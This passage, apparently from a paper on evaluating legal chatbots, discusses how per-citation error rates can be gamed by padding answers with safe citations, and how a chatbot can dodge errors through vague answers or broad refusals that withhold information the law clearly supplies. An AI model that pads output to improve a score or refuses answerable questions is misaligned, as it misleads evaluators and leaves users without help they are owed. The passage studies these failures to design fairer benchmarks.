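A developer who knows the scale could improve a score without describing cases any better, most easily by adding safe citations. If B adds 100 correct citations for points that nobody disputes, its penalty falls from 34 per 100 citations to 17, although all ten errors remain. In the data from Seo and colleagues, the rate of infidelity was lower in answers with more citations (28%, down from 35%), but the share of unsuitable sources was higher (31%, up from 22%). Nothing suggests that the developers were gaming a metric, but a rate per citation can clearly change with the number of citations. Grading only consequential claims and reporting penalties per question would remove most of the benefit of adding safe citations.

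A chatbot could also avoid errors by being vague. *Harrow* supports the claim that "Courts have considered whether landlords must give notice", but the claim is useless. Refusing to answer is even safer. In a small trial of their labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions, including one that was a broad refusal or a general disclaimer. These refusals and disclaimers made no unsupported claims, but they withheld information that the law clearly supplied. Taranukhin and Shwartz would therefore grade usefulness separately, and limit the credit for a refusal when a narrower answer was available.

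Secrecy can help if it covers only the test questions. Lawyers and developers need to see the definitions and weights in order to challenge them, so researchers can publish those. They can also pair each question with a near copy that has a different answer, as Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend. For example, a chatbot that has learned to say "60 days" about appeals against the Department of Veterans Affairs would also be asked about appeals against a private company, for which the limit is 30 days.
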